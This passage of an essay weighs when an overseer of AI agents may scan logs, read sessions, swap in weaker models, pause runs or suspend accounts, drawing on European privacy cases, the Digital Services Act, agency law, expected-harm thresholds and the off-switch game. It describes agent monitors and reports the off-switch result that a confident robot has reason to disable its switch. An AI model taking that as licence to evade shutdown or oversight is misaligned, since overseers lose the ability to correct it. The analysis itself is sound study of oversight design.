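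The three dissenting judges, De Gaetano, Yudkivska and Grozev (2019), thought in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* that the Spanish courts had failed to strike a fair balance, given that Spanish law required employers to inform people before filming them. A smaller panel of the Court had reached the same conclusion in 2018. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Use of covert CCTV to uncover workplace theft did not breach Article 8* (2019) that the panel contrasted the case with an earlier German one, in which the employer filmed only suspects, for two weeks and in a limited area. The Spanish supermarket had filmed all its staff on a general suspicion and without a time limit, but the Court emphasised in its later judgment that the filming had lasted only ten days.

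In both cases, the larger panel reversed the smaller one. The smaller panels had each voted six to one, finding that Romania had not violated Bărbulescu's rights and that Spain had violated the cashiers'. An overseer can use the factors to decide what to consider, but experienced judges can apply them to the same facts and reach opposite results. Someone deciding in minutes whether to open an agent's session can't count on the test for a clear answer.

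### Collecting everything and reading little

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. United Kingdom* (2021), the same court considered British intelligence agencies' bulk interception of communications, including those of people whom nobody suspected of anything. The Court did not forbid bulk interception. It held that reasonable suspicion, which it expects when a state targets an individual, matters less for bulk interception, which is usually meant to discover threats rather than investigate a known suspect.

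The Court divided the process into stages. The agencies first collect and briefly store communications, then search them automatically using selectors, such as an email address. Analysts read some of the results, and the agencies may keep what they learn or share it. The intrusion grows at each stage, so the safeguards must grow too. The Court also required an independent body to authorise the interception at the outset, and independent supervision and review afterwards.

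Britain's system failed that test. A government minister, rather than an independent body, had approved the warrants. The applications did not specify the categories of selectors, and the agencies did not need prior internal approval to use selectors linked to an identifiable person. The Court therefore found a violation of Article 8, even though it accepted bulk interception in principle.

An overseer of agents could follow the same pattern by storing logs, scanning them automatically and letting people read only what the scan selects. But the judgment is weaker support for a company than for a state, because the Court was dealing with threats to national security and a government answerable to independent supervisors. A developer that scans its customers' sessions may face no danger of that size and have no outside body to approve its searches.

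### Using the logs for one purpose only

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits what personal data an overseer may collect and how it may use that data. The purpose limitation principle requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. The data minimisation principle requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes.

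Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company that keeps agent logs to detect attacks would have difficulty justifying their use to rank its programmers by productivity. Data minimisation would count against keeping every document an agent opened if a list of file names and destinations were enough to detect the attacks. These principles make it harder to use a well-founded search to gather general information about the user, but they don't determine how much suspicion an overseer needs to start one.

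Stating such principles does not ensure that anyone follows them. The Romanian appeal court in *Bărbulescu* listed necessity, purpose, transparency and proportionality, all drawn from the directive that preceded the GDPR, and still upheld the dismissal. The European Court called the appeal court's claim to have struck a fair balance "somewhat formal and theoretical", because the appeal court had not explained how the principles applied to that employee and company. An overseer could likewise publish a list of principles without explaining how they apply to a particular case.

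### How much suspicion each measure needs

If an overseer's powers should grow with its evidence, they could be tied to four thresholds: no suspicion, an automated flag, reasonable suspicion, and a credible and imminent danger. Legal rulings support pairing some of these thresholds with particular interventions, but the other pairings are inferences.

Even without suspicion, an overseer could keep logs and run an automated scan for a short list of serious dangers, if it had told users about both. *Bărbulescu* allows monitoring with clear advance notice if the other factors are satisfied, and *Big Brother Watch* allows bulk collection under strict safeguards. Neither case concerned AI agents, so applying them here is an inference.

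An automated flag gives the overseer something specific to examine. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) describe monitoring programs that can log a suspicious message, block it, or send it to a person for review, and a coordinating program that can quarantine the agent responsible. They are writing about the design of security software and do not try to show that a flag morally justifies each response. *Big Brother Watch* gives some support for letting a person read flagged material under tighter rules than those for the scan.

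One can also infer that a flag can justify a block or a short pause that the user can reverse, but not searching older sessions or suspending an account. A flag does not always indicate wrongdoing, since OpenAI's own testers set off alerts. How reliable a flag must be to justify stronger measures depends on the harm at stake.

*López Ribalda* directly supports pairing reasonable suspicion with limited secret monitoring. It allowed hidden cameras to record cashiers on reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, where the monitoring was limited in time, place and purpose. One can infer that an overseer with similar evidence could secretly read a suspected user's sessions. Letting the overseer secretly change what the agent does would be a much bigger step. The cameras did not alter the cashiers' work, whereas a user who unknowingly receives a weaker model or a degraded answer may rely on the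 result. The ruling did not cover that kind of deception.

The case for suspending an account openly, rather than reading it secretly, is also an inference. Open suspension may harm the user more, but the user at least knows about it and can appeal. *Bărbulescu* requires that monitored employees can go to court, which suggests that an appeal to the company alone would be a weak safeguard.

A danger is credible and imminent when there is a specific, believable sign that serious harm is about to happen, for example when an agent has obtained a password to a hospital's systems and begun deleting records. The overseer could then stop the agent immediately and explain afterwards. None of the three judgments sets this threshold for agents, but it follows from the proportionality test, since nothing milder would work in the time available.

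This threshold concerns urgency, while the others concern evidence of wrongdoing, and either can be present without the other. The user of the agent in the hospital may have given it a harmless task. The overseer would then be justified in shutting the agent down, but would have no grounds to read the user's other sessions or suspend their account. Conversely, a strongly suspected user may pose no immediate danger, which leaves the overseer time to investigate or get approval.

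### Whether the rules fit a record of a machine

All these rules protect people. An agent's log is partly a record of what a machine did, but it also contains the user's instructions, the documents they shared and often information about other people, so the user's interest in privacy arguably carries over completely. In Bărbulescu's case, Romanian prosecutors had rejected a criminal complaint partly because the company owned the computers and the internet connection. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless held that Article 8 protected messages sent from an account he had created for work. It would be odd if an employee lost that protection by typing the same personal details into an agent instead of a messaging program.

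The other response is that checking whether an agent ran a command to delete a database doesn't intrude on anyone's private life. An agent has no family or correspondence of its own, and the company whose systems it uses is responsible for what it does there, so on this view reading its commands is like inspecting machinery. *López Ribalda* offers some support, because the judges held that workers can expect less privacy at a checkout open to the public than in a closed office. Similarly, an agent's upload to a stranger's server affects other people in a way that a private draft does not.

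The two responses are compatible if an overseer can separate the agent's actions from the user's words. The overseer could check which commands the agent ran, which files it changed and where it sent data with little justification, but would need grounds for suspicion before reading the conversation to find out why the user had asked for those actions. This would resemble the distinction between the flow of messages and their content.

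The separation would be imperfect. An agent that books a clinic appointment may put the patient's illness in the booking command, and its working notes often restate what the user told it. An overseer's log of a coding session can also contain personal data, including whatever an identifiable programmer typed. Nannini and colleagues list the GDPR among the laws that apply to agents handling customer orders, job applications, invoices and sales leads, but not in their entry for coding agents. However, their list concerns the agents' typical tasks rather than the contents of an overseer's logs.

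People also disagree about whether an automated scan intrudes on the user if no person reads the result. Macnish himself argues in *Mass Surveillance* that automated mass surveillance involves no significant loss of privacy. Even if he is right, the user still has an interest at stake when a person opens the session or the scan leads to an intervention. The case for requiring suspicion is therefore strongest at those two points and weakest for an automated check of the agent's commands.

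### Where the suspicion would come from

Defenders of constant watching object that an overseer who must wait for suspicion may never have any, because most of the evidence about an agent is in the log that the overseer is not supposed to read. The supermarket manager had outside evidence before he installed the hidden cameras, since his stock did not match his sales. With agents, outside evidence may arrive only after the damage, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in, so relying on it means accepting that some harm will happen first and that some will never come to light.

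Supporters of the suspicion requirement can answer by allowing a general scan of agents' actions and requiring suspicion for everything beyond it. This brings them close to defenders of constant watching who would limit what the monitor may report. The two sides still disagree about what the first scan may read. Defenders of constant watching would include the whole trajectory, with the conversation and the agent's reasoning, while supporters of the suspicion requirement would include only commands and destinations, or whatever else is needed to detect a listed danger.

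The narrower scan may miss that an action contradicts the user's request. For an agent with access to a hospital or a payment system, that may be reason enough to scan the whole trajectory, because the narrower scan, though less intrusive, does not achieve the same aim. The proportionality test can therefore justify constant automated monitoring for some agents, even though its supporters usually start out opposed to such monitoring.

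A general scan also lets the overseer create its own suspicion. If the overseer makes the monitor more sensitive, the monitor will flag more users, and the overseer will have grounds to read more sessions even though nobody's behaviour has changed. The judges in *Big Brother Watch* faced a similar problem with selectors, the search terms used to filter intercepted communications. They wanted the categories of selector independently approved in advance, with additional checks on any selector aimed at an identifiable person. An outside body could similarly approve the list of dangers that an agent monitor looks for, and require separate approval before an overseer wrote a rule aimed at one customer. Because approval would come before the scan began, it would not delay the response to a dangerous action.

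## The case for telling the user and leaving the decision to them

Some people care more about what the user knows than about whether the overseer has grounds for suspicion. They argue that an AI agent works on the user's behalf, with authority the user gave it, so the user should be told when somebody else changes what it does and should normally have the final say on whether the work continues.

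On this view, users don't have to approve every step. Even experienced programmers don't check everything. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight. But when an overseer wants to step in, the user should decide what happens. An agent might send forty routine emails without asking anyone, but if a monitor stops the forty-first, the user should be told and decide whether to send it.

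### What a human agent owes the person they work for

The argument comes from the law of agency, which covers cases where one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) and under the principal's control, as a lawyer acts for a client. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses this law to examine AI agents, with the user as the principal. He draws mainly on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law.

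Under the Restatement, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want to know or that matter to the agent's duties. The agent must follow lawful instructions, interpret unclear ones reasonably, and sometimes ask what the principal meant. The agent also owes a fiduciary duty of loyalty, which means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The agent can't profit privately from the principal's business, help the other side in a deal, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for someone else.

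Suppose a couple hire a lawyer to buy a house, and the lawyer agrees, at the seller's request, not to mention a defect found in the survey. Even if the house is still worth the price, the couple would have good reason to feel betrayed, because the lawyer took instructions from someone else and kept that from them. On this view, a silent intervention wrongs the user in much the same way, because the agent appears to be working for the user while it follows another party's orders.

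Kolt points out that fiduciary duties are partly preventive, since an agent who must disclose a conflict of interest early has less chance to exploit it. Users of AI agents may not know that a conflict exists. Private companies build the most advanced agents, and a company could block an action to protect its revenue as easily as to protect the public. A user who doesn't know about the intervention can't ask whose interest it served. Anthropic's hidden limit of June 2026 raised this worry because it restricted work that Anthropic's competitors do.

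The legal comparison has limits. An AI agent is not a legal person, and it is unclear what it "knows". A model may have no information that an overseer has just used it to replace a stronger one. Kolt therefore uses agency law to identify problems, not as rules that already bind AI agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also advises against applying the law directly and treats it as a guide to the harms designers should avoid. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) goes further and proposes fiduciary duty as the standard for AI systems that act for people. In practice, the duty to tell the user would have to fall on the company that intervenes.

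The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that the law treat large technology companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty towards the people whose data they hold. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, build on that idea but note the criticism that it would let companies go on collecting data to target advertising. They want the product itself to be loyal, and they define an AI system as loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose the rest, and prioritise the user's interests. They also want such a system to explain its decisions and involve users in them, partly so that a person can step in when an automated decision fails.

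These arguments support telling the user more strongly than they support giving the user the last word. Kolt rejects the goal of single-minded loyalty to the user because other people have interests too, and he leaves open how far a company may expect its agents to serve the company's interests. But a company can have a good reason to overrule a user without having a good reason to hide that it did so.

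### Why silence can be worse than a refusal

Suppose a charity's bookkeeper asks an agent to find duplicate payments in a year of accounts. A monitor wrongly flags some of the bank data as evidence of fraud, and the overseer sends the rest of the job to a weaker model without telling her. If the overseer had refused openly, she would have lost an afternoon and done the check by hand or with another company's agent. Instead she receives a report that looks complete but misses a third of the duplicates, and the trustees rely on it to approve the accounts.

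The weaker model is only part of the problem, since all models make mistakes. People decide how carefully to check work partly by how much they trust whoever did it. The bookkeeper knew from experience that the usual model found nearly everything, and the overseer gave her no reason to think this time was different. She also couldn't appeal against the false alarm, because she didn't know about it.

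An overseer who intervenes secretly also loses useful information. Users who are told about an intervention can report a false alarm, and enough reports would reveal a faulty monitor. Otherwise, they may complain only that the agent has got worse, or not complain at all.

Supporters of notice can accept an overseer's argument that a weaker answer is often more useful than a refusal, especially when the job is urgent. The overseer could have used the weaker model and said so at the top of the report, which would have given the bookkeeper both an answer and a reason to check it. Without that notice, the overseer might also have a legal problem. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that consumer protection agencies could arguably treat a system as deceptive if it seems to act for its users but acts for others.

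The case for notice is weaker when an intervention leaves the result unchanged. If a monitor removes a malicious instruction from a web page and the agent then finishes the job as asked, the overseer has protected the user's authority over the agent. A log entry may be enough, because the Restatement's duty to inform covers only facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the work.

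### The duty to give reasons in European law

The closest legal model is Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online services such as social networks and search engines. The article applies to hosting services, which store information that their users provide. If a host restricts a user because it considers the user's information illegal or contrary to its terms, it must give the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons" no later than the date the restriction begins.

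The restrictions include removing content, stopping payments, and suspending the service or the account. They also include demotion, where a host leaves a post online but makes it less visible. Demotion resembles a silent switch to a weaker model, because in both cases everything seems to work and users may blame themselves for the poor result. The EU's legislators still required hosts to give a statement of reasons for demotion.

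The statement must include:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it will last;
- the facts the host relied on and, where relevant, whether it acted on a complaint or on its own investigation;
- whether the host used automated tools to find the content or make the decision;
- the law or contractual term that the host thinks the content breaches, and why;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

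Article 14 separately requires providers to describe their restrictions in their terms and conditions, including any decisions made by algorithm. The Act therefore requires a host to tell users both what its rules are and when it applies one to them, so a host cannot satisfy Article 17 by pointing to its terms.

Article 17 has three exceptions. A host need not explain itself if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the material is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is roughly spam. The article also does not apply when a court or other authority has ordered the host to act against illegal content. The host must still inform the user under Article 9, with reasons, but the authority can decide when. A host cannot use these exceptions merely because it fears an explanation would help the user get round its rules.

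The right to appeal is narrower because it covers only online platforms (hosts that spread users' content to the public) and generally exempts small companies. A platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and cannot rely entirely on automated tools to decide them. Users can also go to court or to a certified independent body, although that body cannot impose a binding settlement. Larger platforms must publish how many decisions they reverse after complaints, a kind of evidence that silent interventions never produce.

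Article 17 probably does not reach most interventions in an AI agent's work. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, with extra duties from January 2027, but Article 17 binds hosts. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that it remains to be seen whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right. Even the search label was open to dispute in February, when Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for applying it to a service that writes answers instead of listing links.

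A company that stores its users' files and conversations might count as a host. Article 17 could then apply if the company suspended an account because the user had uploaded malicious code. Applying the article to a command the agent wrote by itself would be a stretch, because the company would be reacting to the agent's action and not to information the user had provided. For most interventions in an agent's work, Article 17 is therefore only an analogy.

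### What an overseer would have to provide

An overseer that followed the analogy would tell users about an intervention before they relied on the result. If a weaker model did the work, the notice would have to appear with the output, since many users never open a log. Aguirre and colleagues warn that companies tend to bury disclosures in terms that nobody reads or show them so often that people dismiss them, as with privacy notices. To avoid too many notices, the overseer could interrupt users only when an intervention affects the result and record the rest.

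The notice should also give a reason the user can check. Suppose a monitor stops an agent from sending a spreadsheet to a supplier. A useful notice would name the file, the destination and the rule against sending customer data outside the company, and state that an automated monitor made the decision. It would not need to reveal which patterns the monitor looks for. If the notice mentioned only "security reasons", the user could not tell whether the monitor had misread the address or the agent had picked the wrong file.

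After a false alarm, the user needs a way to continue. OpenAI's monitor, for example, pauses a session and lets the user resume it. This is harder when the user is asleep or away. Under agency law, a human agent normally needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent, but may appoint one without consent in an emergency if the agent cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests. By analogy, an overseer could stop a runaway deletion overnight and let the user decide what to do in the morning. A pause usually respects the user's authority better than an override because it keeps the choice open, although pausing halfway through moving a database could cause damage.

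Finally, the user needs a record to inspect. The Restatement requires human agents to keep accounts and provide them to the people they act for. The equivalent for AI agents is the ledger of actions that Shavit and colleagues recommend. It should also show what the overseer changed and which model did the work. Kolt notes that developers can design AI agents to produce such records automatically, an advantage over human agents. He is less confident about records of an agent's reasoning, which can be too long for a user to follow and may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. A list of actions would be shorter and easier to verify.

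### When the user is the wrongdoer

A user who asks an agent to break into his former partner's email has no claim to the final decision. Even a human agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions, and Aguirre and colleagues concede that loyal assistants would not restrain people who mean harm.

Supporters of the view can reply that an open refusal prevents the break-in just as well as a secret one. The overseer may have mistaken legitimate security research for an attack, and the user can correct the mistake only if the overseer explains the refusal. Article 17 supports this reply, because it requires a host to give the user reasons even when it believes the user has posted something illegal.

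Defenders of this view must accept exceptions to the user's right to continue, and sometimes to immediate notice as well. If the man would attack his former partner on learning that the police were coming, telling him at once could get her hurt. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to inform the police promptly, and it does not mention telling the user. When an authority orders a provider to hand over information about a user, Article 10 lets the authority decide when the user learns of it. Someone outside the company therefore controls the delay, a check that would be missing if a developer decided by itself not to tell a user.

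### When the harm falls on other people

Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user accidentally arranges two dinners for the same evening, one with his wife for their twentieth anniversary and one with a visiting secretary-general. His loyal assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane, which also delays everyone else on board.

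They answer that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's manners and values, and that designers could require it to give other people's interests a minimum weight. Reflecting the user's values protects other people only if the user is considerate, and requiring a minimum weight already limits the user's authority. In another of their examples, a passenger rushing to hospital asks a self-driving car to go slightly over the speed limit. The assistant points out that this is illegal, and the passenger accepts responsibility. The passenger can agree to pay the fine, but cannot accept the added risk on behalf of a pedestrian.

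Users often know things an overseer does not. An agent that is about to delete a shared folder may look dangerous even though everyone who used the folder agreed to the deletion last week. The overseer should therefore ask the user when there is time. But the user's answer is only evidence that the others agreed. An overseer might accept it for a folder of old meeting notes but insist on hearing from the hospital before an agent deletes patients' records.

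Agency law covers agents who serve several principals. A trustee, for example, may have to treat all the beneficiaries impartially, and an agent can sometimes resolve a conflict by getting everyone's consent. Kolt thinks this would be highly impractical for a popular AI system with thousands or millions of principals, and people whom an agent affects but does not serve are even harder to consult. Supporters of leaving the decision to the user therefore have to give up the user's final say when an action could seriously harm people who have not agreed to it. They can still insist that the user be told what the overseer did and why.

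People harmed by an agent may deserve an explanation too. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act lets anyone report content to a host as illegal, and requires the host to tell them what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. A similar procedure for agents would let a website owner report an agent that kept attacking the site and find out what the overseer had done.

### When the employer owns the account

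The person typing instructions is not always the person whose interests the agent should serve. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic asked its model Claude to run an office vending machine at a profit. Employees talked Claude into steep discounts, and the machine lost money. An improved version ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. If the employees had been entitled to make the final decision, the owner of the stock would have had to pay for their choices.

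An employer that buys agents for its staff has a similar claim to decide. An employee using the agent acts for the firm, so the firm can choose whether the agent may upload a file or must use a cheaper model. Aguirre and colleagues accept that designers could make an AI system loyal to a company instead of a person, though they think the word "loyalty" fits less well when people in a group want different things.

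An employee who uses an agent needs to know about interventions that affect the work. Suppose a firm blocks its agents from opening the file on a confidential supplier. An accountant who doesn't know about the block asks an agent for a list of all the year's payments and signs the incomplete list it produces. Her manager may blame her for the omission, and the firm has an inaccurate view of its accounts because of its own block. A message saying that the agent had left out restricted records would prevent both problems without revealing what the records contain.

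Supporters of this view must therefore leave the decision to the employer, and they may also have to accept delayed notice while the employer investigates an employee it reasonably suspects. They have less reason to make these concessions when the developer intervenes in the employer's account, because the developer then overrules both the employer and the employee. The employer should hear about the intervention so that it can appeal or find another supplier, and the employee should hear about it before using the result.

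## The case for setting the threshold by expected harm

Some people think an overseer should intervene when the harm it expects from letting the agent continue is greater than the harm it expects from stopping the agent by mistake. On this view, how much suspicion an overseer needs depends on the stakes. A one-in-a-hundred chance that an agent is about to wipe a hospital's records is a good reason to pause it, but the same chance that it is about to misname a file is not.

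Setting the threshold by expected harm suits people who judge oversight by its results. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they warn that human overseers can introduce errors of their own. An overseer that weighs expected harm has to count those errors too.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a monitor flags an action, and the overseer estimates the probability that it is dangerous as p. Let H be the harm from a dangerous action, C the loss from wrongly stopping a harmless one, and r the share of H that an intervention prevents. For a block that arrives before the command runs, r might be 1, but for an alert half an hour after a deletion it is close to 0, unless someone kept a copy.

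If the overseer does nothing, the expected loss is pH. If it intervenes, things can go wrong in two ways. The action may have been harmless, with probability 1 − p, and stopping it costs C. Or the action may have been dangerous, and the part of the harm that the intervention can't prevent, (1 − r)H, happens anyway. Intervening is therefore better when

pH > (1 − p)C + p(1 − r)H.

The unpreventable harm occurs whatever the overseer does, so it cancels out and leaves prH > (1 − p)C. Solving for p gives the threshold:

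p > C / (C + rH).

Here p is the chance that this particular flagged action is dangerous, which depends on the monitor's precision.

The legal scholar John Kaplan derived the same rule in 1968 for how sure a jury should be before it convicts. His rule, set out in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, is that the jury should convict if P × Dg > (1 − P) × Di, where P is the probability of guilt, Dg is how bad it is to acquit a guilty person, and Di is how bad it is to convict an innocent one. This means P must be above 1 / (1 + Dg/Di), which is the threshold for agents with Di in place of C and Dg in place of rH. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the jury needs to be about 91 per cent sure. If the two mistakes are equally bad, anything over 50 per cent is enough.

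Kaplan's rule includes only the effects of mistakes, but correct verdicts also have good and bad effects. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, explains how the legal scholar Laurence Tribe added these to the formula in 1971. With them included, plausible values for correct verdicts can put the standard of proof anywhere from 55 to 95 per cent, even if everyone agrees on the ten-to-one ratio.

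In the formula for agents, r accounts for the harm that remains after a correct intervention, but the formula leaves out what the user loses from that intervention. An honest user can lose access to their whole account, for example, if their agent malfunctions and the overseer has to suspend the account to stop it. If the user loses as much from a correct intervention as from a mistaken one, the threshold rises to C / (rH).

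Philosophers disagree about whether courts should use such calculations. Günther (2026) defends them in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* and wants judges to minimise the expected costs of their decisions. Jellema thinks the approach suits preventive measures better than punishment, because prevention already involves predicting future harm, whereas punishment raises questions of guilt and desert. Stopping an agent is usually preventive. An overseer also has more options than a jury, which must either convict or acquit. It can block one command, pause the run or close the account, and each of these has its own threshold.

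### What it takes to block, pause or suspend

Suppose a firm's coding agent is about to run a command that might wipe a shared database, which would cost $40,000 to rebuild. Blocking the command, pausing the agent's overnight run or suspending its account would each prevent all of the damage, so r is 1. Wrongly blocking the command would waste $8 of somebody's time while the agent finds another way to do the job. Wrongly pausing the run would cost $400 in lost computing and a late start. Wrongly suspending the account would leave a team idle for days and cost $20,000. These figures are illustrative.

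| Intervention | Cost if the overseer is wrong (C) | Probability of danger needed |
|---|---|---|
| Block one command | $8 | about 0.02% |
| Pause the overnight run | $400 | about 1% |
| Suspend the account | $20,000 | about 33% |

An overseer that estimated a 5 per cent chance of harm could block the command or pause the run, but could not suspend the account. The formula therefore meets part of the legal test of proportionality, because under it a heavier measure needs stronger suspicion.

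It also gives a reason to prefer the mildest measure that works. The table compares each intervention with doing nothing, but the overseer also needs to compare them with each other. If a block prevents all the damage, there is no reason to suspend the account even when the danger is 90 per cent likely, because suspension costs more and prevents no further harm. Suppose instead that a determined user would get round a block half the time. Suspension would then prevent another $20,000 of harm, at an additional cost of $19,992 if the overseer is wrong. The overseer should choose suspension over a block only if the danger is more than about 50 per cent likely, which is higher than the 33 per cent threshold for choosing suspension over doing nothing.

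The thresholds depend heavily on r. If the overseer notices the command so late that it can save only a tenth of the data, the threshold for pausing the run rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and the threshold for suspending the account rises to 83 per cent. An overseer with slow monitors therefore has less justification for heavy measures, even when the danger is just as serious.

Telling the user can also change the figures. Suppose the overseer suspects that a user is a thief and can pause the run openly or silently. An open pause costs an innocent user $400, but it alerts a thief, who would get round it half the time. A silent pause always stops the thief, but an innocent user takes two days to discover it and loses $3,000. On these figures, the overseer should do nothing if the chance of a thief is below about 2 per cent, pause openly between 2 and 12 per cent, and pause silently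 above 12 per cent. Even leaving out any damage that secrecy does to other users' trust, the calculation does not support silence as a default, because secrecy makes mistakes more expensive and has to prevent enough extra harm to make up for that.

The formula doesn't limit what the overseer may count as harm, so a developer could include its own lost sales in H. Supporters need a separate rule about which harms count, like the one Macnish proposes for surveillance.

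### When an override improves on the agent's choice

An intervention is worthwhile only if the overseer's judgment adds something to the agent's. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model of a robot and a human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

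Suppose the robot is an agent deciding whether to delete a folder. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the deletion is worth $10 to its user and a 40 per cent chance that it will cost them $10. If it acts at once, the user's expected gain is $2. If it switches itself off, the user gains nothing. If it waits for the user to decide, and the user always decides correctly, the deletion happens only when it is useful, and the expected gain is $6. Waiting is better even though the deletion is more likely to help the user than harm them.

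Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by leaving the decision to a human who always chooses correctly. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the human's choice gives it information it lacks. A robot that is certain what the human wants has nothing to learn from that choice, so it has a reason to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational.

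The result depends on how often the human makes mistakes. In the folder example, if the user gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate, waiting is better only if that rate is below 40 per cent. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that the deletion is useful, the rate must be below 5 per cent. When a good deletion gains as much as a bad one loses, the overseer has to be wrong less often than the agent would be alone. An override by an overseer who knows less than the agent makes things worse on average.

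The model in the paper is more forgiving of human error. It assumes a "noisily rational" human, who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × q.

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises with the action's true value, and q is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The left-hand term is the benefit of learning from someone whose decisions track what is good for them. The right-hand term is the expected loss if the robot's switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike. The benefit can disappear when the robot has good reason to be confident and the human does not understand the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example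 that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off switch.

They also found that designers can't solve the problem by making a robot doubt everything. A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants defers more often but is less useful, and the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions it must choose from.

Several of these assumptions fail for an overseer of AI agents. The human in the game presses the switch only to serve her own interests, which the robot is also trying to serve. A developer that overrides a customer's agent may have interests that differ from the customer's. Waiting has no downside in the game, whereas pausing an overnight run costs money. Real people's mistakes may also follow patterns other than the one the game assumes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern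 of human error, arguing that the original assumptions are usually unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) applies the model to situations where information is limited.

Overriding a user is a slightly different problem, because the user has given an order and the overseer thinks it is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who knows what she wants but sometimes orders the wrong thing. She gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot infers her preferences from them, then either obeys or does what it thinks she would prefer. A monitor does something similar when it blocks the deletion of remote branches because the user's other requests all suggest that they meant only the local ones.

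A robot that has a correct model of the human and makes the best use of it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys. If the human never errs, the best robot obeys her too. If she makes mistakes, it does better than the obedient robot. This advantage is eventually larger when she is more error-prone, although the robot takes longer to learn her preferences because her orders reveal less about them.

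The condition about the model is hard to meet. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot's model left out some of the features the human cared about. The robot then disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features as well as the right ones was more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed. They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeyed the first ten orders and used them to check its model. If the orders did not fit the model, the robot kept obeying. This prevented much of the damage from missing features.

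An overseer's monitor often lacks relevant information, such as the fact that a strange-looking command is routine at a particular firm. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should err on the side of obedience until their models are good enough. This gives an overseer that wants to save users from their own mistakes a further reason to ask them before overriding them. It is a much weaker reason to defer when the danger is to someone else, because Milli and colleagues' analysis considers only what the person giving the orders wants.

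### When the possible harm is enormous

The formula gives strange results when the possible harm, H, is very large. Suppose a developer believes an agent helping with biology could contribute to a disaster costing $4 billion. If suspending an account costs $20,000, then under the formula the developer should suspend it whenever the chance of disaster exceeds one in 200,000. Very few biologists could prove that their risk was lower than that. If the developer imagines a worse disaster, the threshold falls further, until the formula could justify suspending almost anyone and reading everything they had written.

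Jellema ran into the same problem in a less extreme case. He imagined a law that would let courts detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years to prevent further violence. He first assumed that failing to detain a dangerous person was ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one. The formula gave a threshold of roughly 10 per cent, which he thought far too low.

He went back to the ten-to-one ratio and found that it came from comparing three days in hospital with a killing. Two years is much longer, and most assaults are not murders, so he changed the values to make the two mistakes nearly equally bad. This raised the threshold to around 50 per cent.

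One could object that Jellema adjusted the numbers until he liked the answer. He defends this as a way of testing principles against judgments about particular cases, and points out that critics can see and challenge his assumptions. This is a fair defence, but it shows that the formula can't settle the argument by itself, because an overseer that feels sure the threshold should be low can choose an H that makes it low.

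Supporters can reply that the overseer should use the harm it has reason to expect from this action rather than the worst it can imagine. In the biology case, it probably has no evidence that would distinguish a chance of one in 200,000 from one in 20 million, so its decision would rest on a guess. Jellema notes that some legal systems require courts not only to find the probability high enough but also to be confident in the probability itself. An overseer could adopt a similar rule and suspend an account only if it had specific evidence about that user.

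Another reply is that a milder measure might prevent nearly as much harm. Suppose that having an expert check the biologist's request costs $50 and would prevent 99 per cent of the expected harm. Suspending the account instead would then be justified only if the chance of disaster exceeded about one in 2,000. This threshold is a hundred times higher than before, but still very low. If the harm is large enough, preventing the remaining 1 per cent of the expected harm can justify almost any measure.

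People who hold this view therefore have to accept tiny thresholds for catastrophic harms or add a limit that does not come from the formula, such as a demand for specific evidence. Adding a limit seems more defensible for heavy measures, because probability estimates are least reliable for the catastrophic harms that most affect the result. But a demand for specific evidence could leave an overseer helpless against a new kind of disaster, which has no track record. The limit should therefore not apply to light measures. An automated scan or a brief open pause burdens the user so little that even a small and uncertain chance of disaster can justify it.

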